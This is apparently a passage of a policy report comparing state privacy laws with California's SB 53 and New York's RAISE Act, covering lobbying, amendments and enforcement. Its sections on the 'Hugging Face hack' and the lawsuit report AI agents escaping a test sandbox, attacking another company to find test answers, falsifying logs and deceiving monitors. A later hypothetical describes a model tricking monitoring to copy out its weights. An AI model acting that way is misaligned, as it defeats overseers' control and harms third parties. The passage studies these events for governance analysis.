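EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund's *State of Privacy 2025* (2025) lists Indiana, Iowa, Kentucky, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah as adopting versions of Virginia's law. In Democratic states, lobbyists promoted a Connecticut law as a model. It has slightly stronger protections, such as a browser setting that automatically opts people out of some uses of their data. The Markup (2022) examined the records of 31 states and reported that legislators in Minnesota, Utah, Virginia and Washington said companies had supplied draft language.

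The two advocacy groups criticised the Virginia model mainly for what it left out:

- **A right to sue.** Only the state could enforce the law, so a person whose data a company misused could not take it to court.
- **Limits on collection.** A company could collect data for almost any purpose, provided it disclosed the purpose in its privacy policy.
- **A practical way to delete data.** People had to send a separate request to each of the hundreds or thousands of companies that might hold their data.

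The groups gave nine of the 19 state laws an F and none an A. They are advocates who chose their own criteria, so the exact grades matter less than what the laws leave out. Under both the rule on collection and SB 53, the company must follow a policy it writes itself, and it decides much of what that policy says.

### Did the privacy laws become harder to change?

Lobbyists used the number of matching laws as an argument. In January 2024, the trade group TechNet told a Minnesota legislator that 12 states had borrowed from the Virginia and Connecticut framework and that each new concept could raise compliance costs. In Maine, the lobbyist Andrew Kingman opposed a stricter bill by citing "a clear state privacy template that now covers nearly 25% of the US population", an argument that would apply whether or not the template was good. Kingman represented the State Privacy and Security Coalition,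 whose members include Amazon and Meta.

Kentucky senator Whitney Westerfield, who had sponsored a stronger bill, recalled that everyone told him to follow Virginia. "No one could explain why Virginia was the model," he said. Kentucky eventually passed a Virginia-style law.

The industry was also selective about uniformity. According to Zeng and colleagues, Kingman urged Montana senator Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican, to abandon the Connecticut model, then supported it in Maryland three months later. EPIC's *The Tech Industry Playbook* (2025) adds that lobbyists were pushing Utah's weaker law in Montana. If uniformity had been the main goal, lobbyists would have asked Montana and Maryland for the same text.

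Still, some states pursued stricter privacy laws. Maryland passed a law in 2024 that limits data collection and bans the sale of sensitive data. Vermont's legislature approved a strong bill with a right to sue, but the governor vetoed it and the state senate fell a few votes short of overriding the veto. A bill with strict limits on collection came within a few votes of passing in Maine.

States that had copied the industry's model also strengthened it later. Mayer Brown's *2025 Mid-Year Review* (2025) reported that six states, including Virginia, Connecticut and Kentucky, had expanded the scope of their privacy laws. Virginia has banned the sale of precise location data since July 2026, and Connecticut's ban followed in October, according to Morgan Lewis' *US State Consumer Privacy Law Update* (2026). New Jersey went further and banned all sales of sensitive data. Connecticut now also requires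 companies to disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models.

No state had passed any new comprehensive privacy law in 2025 by early November, according to PYMNTS, so the fact that no industry-written privacy bill passed that year is less encouraging than Zeng and colleagues suggest. The amendments are much better evidence that legislators could depart from the model.

The privacy record therefore supports a modest version of the entrenchment claim. Legislators took years to tighten the rules on what companies could collect and sell, and the ban on private lawsuits has proved more durable. The industry had fought hardest to keep consumers from gaining a right to sue, and Morgan Lewis's account of the 2026 changes includes no new right of that kind.

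The parallel with frontier AI is also imperfect. A Californian law gives Virginians no privacy rights, so even a weak copy gave people in Virginia something. SB 53, as Lapowsky points out, already binds the large developers, so a copy in another state mainly adds a second attorney general who can punish violations. A legislature that spends a session copying it therefore gains less than Virginia did. But a weak AI standard is also harder to entrench for the same reason. If one large state requires an audit of a developer's safety practices, people elsewhere may benefit too, so companies that want to avoid stricter rules have to block them in every important state.

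Lehane also told Politico that OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules, which could help reverse growing public opposition to AI. He may be right about the company's incentives, because a frightening accident at one AI developer could damage all of them, whereas Amazon had little to gain from stricter limits on data its business relied on.

### The best replies to the critics

When states use the same definitions, a legislator who finds a better one can offer it to all of them, and companies have only one change to learn. Connecticut shows that copying can improve a law as well as weaken it. By 2025 it had revised its privacy law three times, often with provisions from other states, according to American Legal Blogger's *Connecticut the Provisions State Adds New Provisions to Its Privacy Law* (2025). For example, it lowered the law's threshold for covering a company from 100,000 consumers'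 data to 35,000, matching Delaware and Maryland.

This is a good answer to the claim that a shared text can never improve, but it is less reassuring about speed, because no one can make several legislatures act at once. One state has to go first, and its legislators will hear that they are creating a patchwork of state laws. Companies that want the public to believe states can amend the text together could help by supporting the first state to act.

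Defenders can also say that a weak law may be the only one that will pass. Bob Duff, the leader of Connecticut's state senate, introduced privacy bills in 2020 and 2021, and both failed. The 2020 version included a right to sue. A weaker bill passed in 2022, and Consumer Reports supported it only to prevent something even weaker. California's experience with frontier AI was similar, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 before signing SB 53.

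Some advocates would rather have no law than a weak one. In 2021, EFF, the digital rights group, and several consumer organisations asked Virginia's governor to veto the state's privacy bill or send it back to the legislature. EPIC later called industry-approved privacy laws worse than nothing. It argued that they give people the illusion of protection, and that companies can cite them when asking Congress for a weak national law that overrides stronger state ones.

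Virginia's later amendments suggest that a weak first law is not always worse than none, because legislators had a statute to build on. But no one knows what Virginia would have passed if the first law had been vetoed. The danger EPIC describes is also greater when Congress is close to acting, as it has been on frontier AI, because a state can't spend five years repairing a weak law if Congress takes away its power to do so.

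Finally, a company may support a rule because it is sensible, and legislators may copy it for the same reason. An essay in ProMarket, replying to Stigler fifty years on, argued that regulation is not generally acquired by industry and that it usually matters a great deal whether regulators expect good consequences. The essay called for a better understanding of where regulators get those beliefs and which information they find credible.

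SB 53 has better origins than Virginia's privacy law because its author based it on the recommendations of the working group that Newsom had appointed. Anthropic's endorsement is therefore poor evidence that the rules are bad. Merit is a less convincing explanation for alignment when legislators delete a duty and can give no reason except that another state lacks it.

### Four tests of the entrenchment claim

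The two sides make different predictions about what companies do and what happens to the laws.

| Test | What critics predict | What defenders of alignment predict |
|---|---|---|
| Did the rules match existing practice? | The laws require little that large developers were not already doing | The laws start from existing practice but make it binding and add useful duties |
| Did alignment weaken a law? | Bills lose important duties when lawmakers match them to the common text | Bills lose conflicting definitions and duplicate paperwork but keep their main protections |
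| Do companies back stricter duties? | Companies support the common text and resist additions to it | Companies support some additions, and other states can then copy them |
| Who bears the cost? | New or smaller competitors bear a disproportionate share | The largest developers bear most of it, and matching rules save money without reducing safety |

Finding that a law matches companies' existing practices would be the least decisive result, because both sides expect a large overlap. It would support the critics only if the law also failed to stop companies from abandoning those practices. A bill that lost a safety duty while being aligned with existing frameworks would be much stronger evidence for the critics, especially if the duty did not conflict with any other state's law.

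Support for stricter duties also needs careful interpretation, because a company gives up very little by endorsing an audit requirement once it is certain to pass. It deserves more credit if it backs the requirement early, accepts the cost and supports the same duty in the next state. Who pays the costs of these laws matters mainly to the charge of favouritism, because the rules could still be too weak even if large developers paid nearly all of them.

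## How closely the rules match what companies already did

California's lawmakers based SB 53 on company practice. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill "codifies" voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, so that the whole industry would compete on equal terms and be more accountable. It remains unclear how much the law added and whether it can hold companies to the practices it made compulsory.

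### SB 53's duties compared with earlier practice

San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI as five Bay Area companies that SB 53 covers. The table compares the law's main duties with what these companies had published or promised before September 2025.

| Duty under SB 53 | Practice before September 2025 | What was new |
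|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | All five had published one | All five now had a legal duty to follow it and to justify material changes |
| Publish a report with each new model | Anthropic published system cards and said OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar practices | All five now had a deadline and a list of required contents; Meta and xAI may have had further to go |
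| Report critical safety incidents to the state | No such duty | The whole duty, for all five |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No such duty | The whole duty, for all five |
| Protect whistleblowers and give them an anonymous channel | State law protected employees who reported lawbreaking | All five now had to provide the channel and could not punish covered employees for reporting a catastrophic danger, even a lawful one |
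| Describe how the company secures its model weights | All five had promised at the Seoul summit to protect them | The description became compulsory, but the law set no minimum level of security |

The rules match what companies already did most closely for public documents. The duties that were new to every company mostly involve confidential reports to the state, so outsiders have little way of judging whether those duties work.

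Anthropic overstated the overlap when it endorsed the bill. The requirements it said would "formalize" existing practice included reporting incidents to California within 15 days and sending the state confidential risk summaries. But its examples of existing practice were all publications, and publishing test results voluntarily is quite different from being required to report an accident to a government office.

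### Lobbying over the EU Code and who signed it

*OpenAI Wants California to Take the Lead in Setting a National Standard* (PYMNTS, 2025) reports that OpenAI lobbied the European Commission to weaken the Code of Practice during drafting. OpenAI's later request to California meant that it could benefit from both a milder code and the code's use elsewhere. The article does not identify the provisions OpenAI objected to, so it does not show how much the lobbying achieved.

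The final Code went beyond existing company policy. CSIS found that the EU's rules cover more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any of the state laws. For example, the EU rules cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. The Code's provisions on outside evaluators also go further than the AI Act, which does not require outside evaluation of models.

The companies' decisions about signing also suggest that the Code required more than existing practice. Meta had already published a safety framework but signed none of the Code. If the safety chapter had only restated what companies already did, Meta could have signed that chapter alone, as xAI did. This is only weak evidence, since a company can object to a code's legal consequences even if it already does most of what the code requires.

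### What lawmakers cut from SB 53

California's bill moved closer to existing practice as it went through the legislature. On 9 July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's office announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the bill would now require disclosure from the largest companies. Lawmakers added an audit requirement that month and removed it before the final vote. The Assembly's appropriations committee released a weaker version on 29 August. Lawmakers amended the bill again on 5 September, and the Assembly passed it a week later by 57 votes to 7.

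The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists the main changes:

| Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|
| Independent audits from 2030 | No audits |
| Maximum penalty of $10 million | Maximum penalty of $1 million |
| Some types of incident were reportable before they caused harm | Several types are reportable only if they cause harm |
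| Contractors had whistleblower protection | Only employees who work on these risks have it |
| Developers would publish risk assessments for internally used models | Developers send the state confidential summaries |
| The Attorney General could adjust which developers the law covered | A state department recommends changes to the legislature |
| The ban on misleading safety statements had no good-faith exemption | Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt |

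Most of these changes reduced what the law would add to existing practice. Audits would have given outsiders a role that the companies could not refuse. Publishing internal risk assessments would have exposed work on models that the public had never seen. The duty to publish a safety framework remained, but all five companies had already published one.

The change to incident reporting, including the narrower rule on stolen model weights, made the law less useful as a warning system. By the time a theft causes death or injury, the weights may have spread too widely to recover.

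The new definition of a whistleblower is also narrow, covering only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who sees an alarming test result may not qualify, and a contractor hired to run the test does not. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the late amendments for restricting eligibility in this way.

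At least one late change made the bill stricter. Lawmakers lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, had questioned the higher number at a hearing.

Companies may also redact trade secrets from their published frameworks if they describe and justify the redactions. They must keep the full text for five years, but SB 53 does not authorize officials to review the redacted passages. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies. Without that power, California cannot easily tell whether a company has hidden a trade secret or an embarrassing weakness.

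### Who asked for the cuts

The committee wrote that lawmakers had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Three trade groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) had said they would oppose the bill unless lawmakers amended it. This is good evidence that industry pressure affected the bill, but it does not show who asked for which change.

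Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. He said Anthropic had provided technical assistance and Wiener had held talks with TechNet. When reporters asked who had requested individual edits, a spokesperson replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions." Less than a week after the final vote, Wiener said he could not recall many of the details. California's open-records law for the legislature exempts lawmakers' correspondence, so the relevant letters may never become public.

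This evidence does not establish that Anthropic or OpenAI removed the audits. OpenAI's known request was for an exemption from the state's requirements, and "technical assistance" could range from correcting a definition to rewriting a duty. The governor may have mattered as much as any company. Newsom had vetoed the previous bill, and Wiener later told KQED that he had worked with the governor to produce a meaningful bill "that he would sign".

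### Anthropic's two documents

Before the law took effect, companies also had to decide how many of their existing promises to put in the framework that California could enforce. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. Anthropic was the first major developer to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework describes how Anthropic evaluates risks such as cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats and loss of control, and how it would respond to a safety incident.

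Anthropic said in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) that much of its new compliance framework came from "practices we've followed for years". It also said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a separate, voluntary document describing what it considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law.

If Anthropic promised an outside review of a risk report only in its voluntary policy and then skipped the review, California probably could not penalise the company for failing to follow its compliance framework. But SB 53 also bans materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, even under a voluntary policy, so the Attorney General could sue if Anthropic told the public that the review had taken place.

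The state might also make the more ambitious argument that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is itself a framework under SB 53. The law defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk, and the policy seems to fit that definition whatever Anthropic calls it. No court has decided whether a company with two such documents can choose which one it must legally obey.

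The changelog in Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions from 2023 to 2025 and five more between February and July 2026. Frequent revision can mean that a company is learning, so the number of versions alone does not show that the policy became weaker.

### OpenAI's baseline framework

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. In it, OpenAI says the document is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements". It serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework the company gives European regulators. When announcing it, OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework would still include internal practices that go beyond what the law requires.

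Using one document for two jurisdictions saves some duplicate work, which is what OpenAI wanted when it wrote to Newsom. Aligning with a stricter regime can also widen what a company's policy covers. The new framework covers harmful manipulation, one of the risks in the EU Code. Marchetti's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* reports that critics complained OpenAI had earlier dropped manipulation from the Preparedness Framework. If they are right, the European rules led OpenAI to restore a subject it had removed from its voluntary policy.

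The label "baseline" is less reassuring. Nolan worries in *OpenAI Mapped Its Safety Stack to the Law* that a company can put its ambitious promises in a policy it can cut at will, and only the legal minimum in the document that binds it. Nolan found no separate compliance document from Google DeepMind at the time. If Google relies on its Frontier Safety Framework to comply with SB 53, it could face penalties for breaking promises that a rival would make only in a voluntary policy. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write a short, cautious framework even if they intend to do more.

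### Is enforceability enough?

Defenders of SB 53 can accept nearly all of this and still say the law made an important change. Before 2026, a developer could stop following its safety policy, and customers might never find out. Now it must either openly change the safety framework the law requires or risk a penalty for breaking it.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues more broadly that starting from company practice is a sensible way to learn. It says governments do not yet know which safety measures work, and the companies have most of the expertise. SB 53 lets companies design their own measures but requires them to disclose evidence, which lawmakers can use to write better rules later. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the paper's co-authors, co-led Newsom's working group and has since joined Anthropic.

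This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but it depends on the government receiving the right evidence and being able to check it. The same report recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The late amendments had made both harder by removing the audits and narrowing the incident reports.

The law also does not stop companies from lowering their standards openly. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Future of Life Institute assessment that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as models approached certain dangers. Some of these changes may have come before SB 53 took effect, but the law would have allowed them afterwards too.

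### The first alleged breach

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said the model had reached the high-risk threshold but that OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

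OpenAI replied that The Midas Project had misinterpreted the framework, although it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". The company had said in the model's safety report that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release.

The watchdog has the better argument about timing. A company that writes its own rule can easily clarify it before it matters. If it waits until it releases a model to do so, outsiders cannot tell whether it is explaining what it always meant or adjusting the rule to fit the product. The Attorney General could still ask a court to interpret the text, but ambiguous wording would make a breach harder to prove. A rule written by the state could also be ambiguous, but the company would have less control over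 how others understood it.

The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, described SB 53's standard as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law. The office has not announced a penalty over the release.

### The Hugging Face hack

A more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack, with the filters that normally prevent cyberattacks switched off. The models found a flaw in the one service connecting their closed test environment to the outside and moved through OpenAI's network to the open internet. They broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to OpenAI's test. According to Mission Local, about 700 AI agents took part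 in the attack.

OpenAI did not have to report the hack to California. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said it "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. The law covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt.

SB 53 does cover one kind of incident even if no one is hurt. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That may read the exclusion too broadly. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, but an investigation found that agents had also falsified parts of their activity logs, and the test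 was arguably not designed to elicit that deception. The state would still have had to decide whether the behaviour materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That limit is reasonable for an ordinary break-in or a stolen password. It is much harder to defend when a developer loses control of its own models and they attack another company, because a frontier safety law should ensure officials learn of such events.

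In this case OpenAI did more than the law required. It published an account of the hack and let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. But it limited their investigation to an 18-day period, even though it had noticed irregular activity earlier. The groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. A state-mandated investigation might not have had those limits.

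The voluntary disclosures were also incomplete, according to the Attorney General. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), citing the state's complaint, reported that OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the figures are right, officials could have learned of dozens of undisclosed incidents under a broader reporting duty. SB 53 required too little reporting to make up for what companies left out, which is a stronger criticism of the law than its resemblance to company policy.

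It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether companies meet the reporting duties they do have, because the reports are confidential. Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### California's lawsuit

California eventually acted against OpenAI. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena to the company and said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had knowingly tested dangerous models without proper safeguards and misled the public about its safety.

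News accounts describe claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but mention no claim for SB 53 penalties. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. He is also seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices, so a breach of SB 53 might support part of the case. But the main allegations, of unsafe testing and deceptive promises, do not depend on SB 53.

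Defenders of SB 53 could argue that the suit shows why published promises matter. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta contrasts OpenAI's assurances about safety with models that cheated, deceived monitors and attacked third parties. Prosecutors can make such comparisons more easily when companies have to publish their frameworks. But OpenAI had been publishing a safety framework since 2023, so California might have had much of the same material without the law.

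OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the hack. The case is still pending, and California has not announced a penalty under SB 53 against any company.

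## How New York's law was rewritten to match California's

New York is the clearest test of whether alignment weakens a law, because its legislators had already passed their own bill when the governor asked them to copy California's. Both houses approved the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. In New York, a governor who dislikes parts of a bill can sign it on condition that legislators promptly amend it. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) reports that Kathy Hochul has actively used these "chapter amendments".

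In December 2025, Governor Hochul proposed replacing the entire text of the RAISE Act with that of SB 53, with minimal changes. After about ten days of bargaining, she signed the June bill on 19 December, and the sponsors introduced the agreed replacement in January. She signed the replacement on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet.

### The three versions

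The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) gives the wording of the first version, and the Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives the wording of the last. Hochul did not publish her December proposal, but two people who reviewed it described it to Lapowsky, and City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* also describes it.

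| | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Amended law, 27 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Dangerous models | A developer may not deploy a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | No ban |
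| Safety document | Must describe protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk | Must describe how the developer approaches each subject | Must describe in detail how the developer handles each subject |
| Reportable incidents | Critical harm, and events such as weight theft that demonstrably raise the risk of it | Events that have already caused harm, according to the sources | Mostly events that have already caused harm |
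| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Distilled models | Count as frontier models if the computing cost more than $5 million | No special rule | No special rule |
| Yearly third-party audit | None | None reported | None |
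| State oversight | The attorney general and the homeland security division receive reports | No new office reported | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules |

The change in coverage matters most for companies that spend heavily but have little revenue. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which is thought to be training large models without revenue. Under the June text, such a company would have had the full set of duties once it had spent $100 million. Under the amended law, it must still publish a basic report on each model and report critical incidents. But the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so the attorney general could not use that clause to fine the company for failing to report.

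The loss of the distillation rule was probably less serious than it sounded. Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one's output so that it acquires similar abilities. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that dropping the rule "let China off the hook", because the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its models this way. But the June text also required a developer to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a company that distilled a powerful model for $6 million and did little else would not have been covered anyway.

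The ban on dangerous releases was the most important duty removed. It was broader than usually described, because the June text defined "deploy" to include using a model as well as offering it to others, except for purposes such as training and testing. The ban would therefore have covered a model that a company ran only inside its own business. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, which might have stopped a release before anyone was hurt, but the amended law's penalty clause lists only fines.

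The June text also entitled the attorney general to a nearly unredacted copy of the safety protocol, and it required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The amended law removes the attorney general's right to that copy and, like California's, lets developers redact trade secrets and keep the full version to themselves.

The rewrite also added requirements that large developers send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use and publish their risk assessments with each new model. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to just over 50. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, notes that the new definition also dropped a demanding test of causation. Under the June bill, harm caused by a third party counted only if the developer's activities were a "substantial factor"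 in it and the third party's conduct was reasonably foreseeable.

### Whether Hochul removed an audit requirement

Several law firms say the bill that Hochul signed in December required a yearly third-party audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists the audit among the key requirements, and Cooley says the March amendments dropped it. If they were right, its removal would be the best evidence that New York lost something by copying California.

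The print of the bill that passed in June, S. 6953-B, has no audit clause. The clause appears in an earlier print, S. 6953-A, on the New York State Senate's website. It would have made large developers hire an auditor every year and publish the report with redactions. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* shows how the prints could be confused, since it names the Assembly's "A" print as the bill Hochul signed.

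The legislature also passed the bill without the earlier print's whistleblower section, which protected employees, contractors and unpaid advisers who reported dangers. Both that section and the audits were dropped before SB 53 became law, so alignment with California cannot explain their removal. Industry opposition may well explain the loss of the audits, as Transformer reported.

The final text's lack of whistleblower protections is also awkward for defenders of the rewrite, because SB 53 has them. A governor who wanted the two states to have the same law could have copied those protections from SB 53.

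### What happens if someone steals a model's weights

Suppose a developer discovers at nine on a Monday morning that an intruder has copied the weights of its most capable model, but nobody has been hurt. The developer's own tests show that the model, without its safeguards, gives real help with making a pathogen.

Under the June 2025 text, the theft is reportable if it provides "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which it almost certainly does given those test results. The developer must tell the attorney general and the homeland security division by nine on Thursday, giving the date, the reasons the theft qualifies and a short description.

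Hochul's December proposal copied California's wording, so a developer would not have to report a theft unless it caused harm. If someone were later hurt, the developer would have 15 days to report the theft.

Under the amended law, the developer still does not have to report the theft, because a theft must be reported only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If it does, the developer has 72 hours to report it from when it determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred.

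The 24-hour rule for emergencies does not cover a theft that has hurt nobody, because the rule applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death, and such a theft is not yet a critical safety incident. The main exception to the harm requirement is for a model that deceives its developer. If the model had tricked the company's monitoring and copied its own weights out, the developer might have to report that, provided the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

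San Francisco Public Press wrote that the original bill required unconditional reporting of stolen weights, and a spokesperson for Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the two sponsors, described it in similar terms. The bill's June text doesn't quite support that description, because a company could have argued that the theft of an encrypted copy without the key had not increased the risk. It would still have covered the thefts that matter most.

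There was a reasonable case for narrowing the June definition. Besides weight theft, it listed unauthorised use of a model and any autonomous behaviour that a user had not asked for. AI agents now do things unasked often enough that Jack Clark's worry about needless reports is fair. But weight theft is easy to recognise and hopefully rare, so legislators could have kept it and cut the vaguer items.

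The wider definition might have covered the Hugging Face hack of July 2026, which OpenAI did not have to report to California. If New York had left the June text alone, it would have been in force by then, and it covered the "critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" where this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed that last condition, but it would have had trouble arguing that models breaking out of a closed test environment and attacking another company was no evidence of increased risk.

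New York may be able to close the gap without a new statute. Under the amended law, the new office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would help safety and transparency. That might let it require developers to report thefts that have not yet hurt anyone. A developer would probably argue that the legislature had defined reportable incidents and left those thefts out, and it is unclear who would win.

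### Which cuts uniformity required

A developer that has to follow two different definitions of a catastrophe needs two sets of thresholds and expensive legal advice. New York avoided this problem by copying California's definition. It avoided similar duplication by copying the list of subjects a safety framework must cover and the required contents of the report on each model. These changes did what defenders of aligning the two laws say the rewrite should do.

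A developer could have obeyed New York's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models without breaking any California rule. Larger fines don't complicate compliance either, since a company that obeys the law pays no fines in either state. Cutting the maximum fine for a first violation by 90% therefore did not reduce duplicate paperwork.

Companies have a better argument against the ban than the risk of a patchwork of state laws. Few developers would withhold a model only from New York, so the state's attorney general and courts would in effect have helped to set release policy for the whole country. That is a serious objection to one state having such power, but it is an objection to the ban itself and would have applied just as much if California had never passed a law.

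The incident definition falls somewhere in between. A wider definition in New York would have burdened companies with extra reports there, but they could still have sent California the reports its law required.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that the act's core transparency requirements "remain largely intact". That is fair, but the firm lists three changes (to coverage, penalties and the starting date) and omits the removal of the release ban, which was the main part of the act that went beyond transparency.

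By the second test, New York's case supports the critics. The rewrite removed at least one major safety duty that did not conflict with California's law, and it made the warning system much weaker. But the law kept or gained enough that it would be unfair to call it a mere copy of California's.

### How much of the text is California's

San Francisco Public Press reported that the provisions New York took from California's law match the original text by about 95%. The outlet did not explain how it calculated the figure, so nobody can reproduce it exactly.

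That description is plausible for the copied parts. Gluck compared the New York and California laws clause by clause and found identical definitions of catastrophic risk and "largely identical" framework duties. The differences in wording are often tiny, such as "handles" for "approaches", and Gluck thinks these may make no practical difference.

The figure cannot describe the whole law, because New York's sections on registering developers and making rules have no counterpart in SB 53. Those sections alone take up about 60 of the new article's roughly 390 printed lines, or 15%. A word count is also a poor guide to how much the differences matter. Changing a deadline from 15 days to 72 hours barely alters the text, and restoring the release ban would add only one sentence.

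New York also improved on one provision it copied from California. Both states can accept a federal standard for incident reports, but New York requires developers that follow the federal standard to send the state a copy of each report at the same time.

### Who asked for the rewrite

At first, industry groups wanted no law. NetChoice's *NY RAISE Act Veto Request* (2025) warned of a "fractured and potentially contradictory web of state laws" and objected that the bill would hold developers responsible for other people's misuse of their models. The Chamber of Progress also asked for a veto. Tech:NYC, which represents New York's technology companies, said in its *Statement After the Conclusion of the 2025 New York Legislative Session* (2025) that the bill "misses the mark" and would burden start-ups.

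The industry's request changed once California had passed SB 53. By December, AI companies and start-ups were suggesting that the RAISE Act mirror that law more closely, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that lobbyists had negotiated changes in that direction by arguing that companies needed uniform state laws. This is fairly direct evidence that the industry asked for alignment and got much of it.

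A copy of SB 53 may not have been the only alternative to no law at all. Insiders told Transformer in October that they thought an outright veto was unlikely, especially now that California had acted. They worried instead that Hochul would weaken the bill. If they were right, the industry could ask her to match SB 53, which was a more respectable request than a veto, just as a veto was becoming harder to get.

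The best-documented spending came from the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer found that the group signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York that year and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other bills. Almost $60,000 of the advertising money went to Google ads about the act, which people saw more than six million times. Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that residents were getting messages that said the act would "destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate".

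The super PAC Leading the Future, which Andreessen Horowitz also backs, had more than $100 million for campaigns across the country. It targeted the other sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, who was running for Congress. One person who had seen Hochul's proposal told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." That is a guess, and her staff may well have started drafting the proposal before the group's advertisement ran, since both appeared in the same week. But the group had been openly targeting Bores since November.

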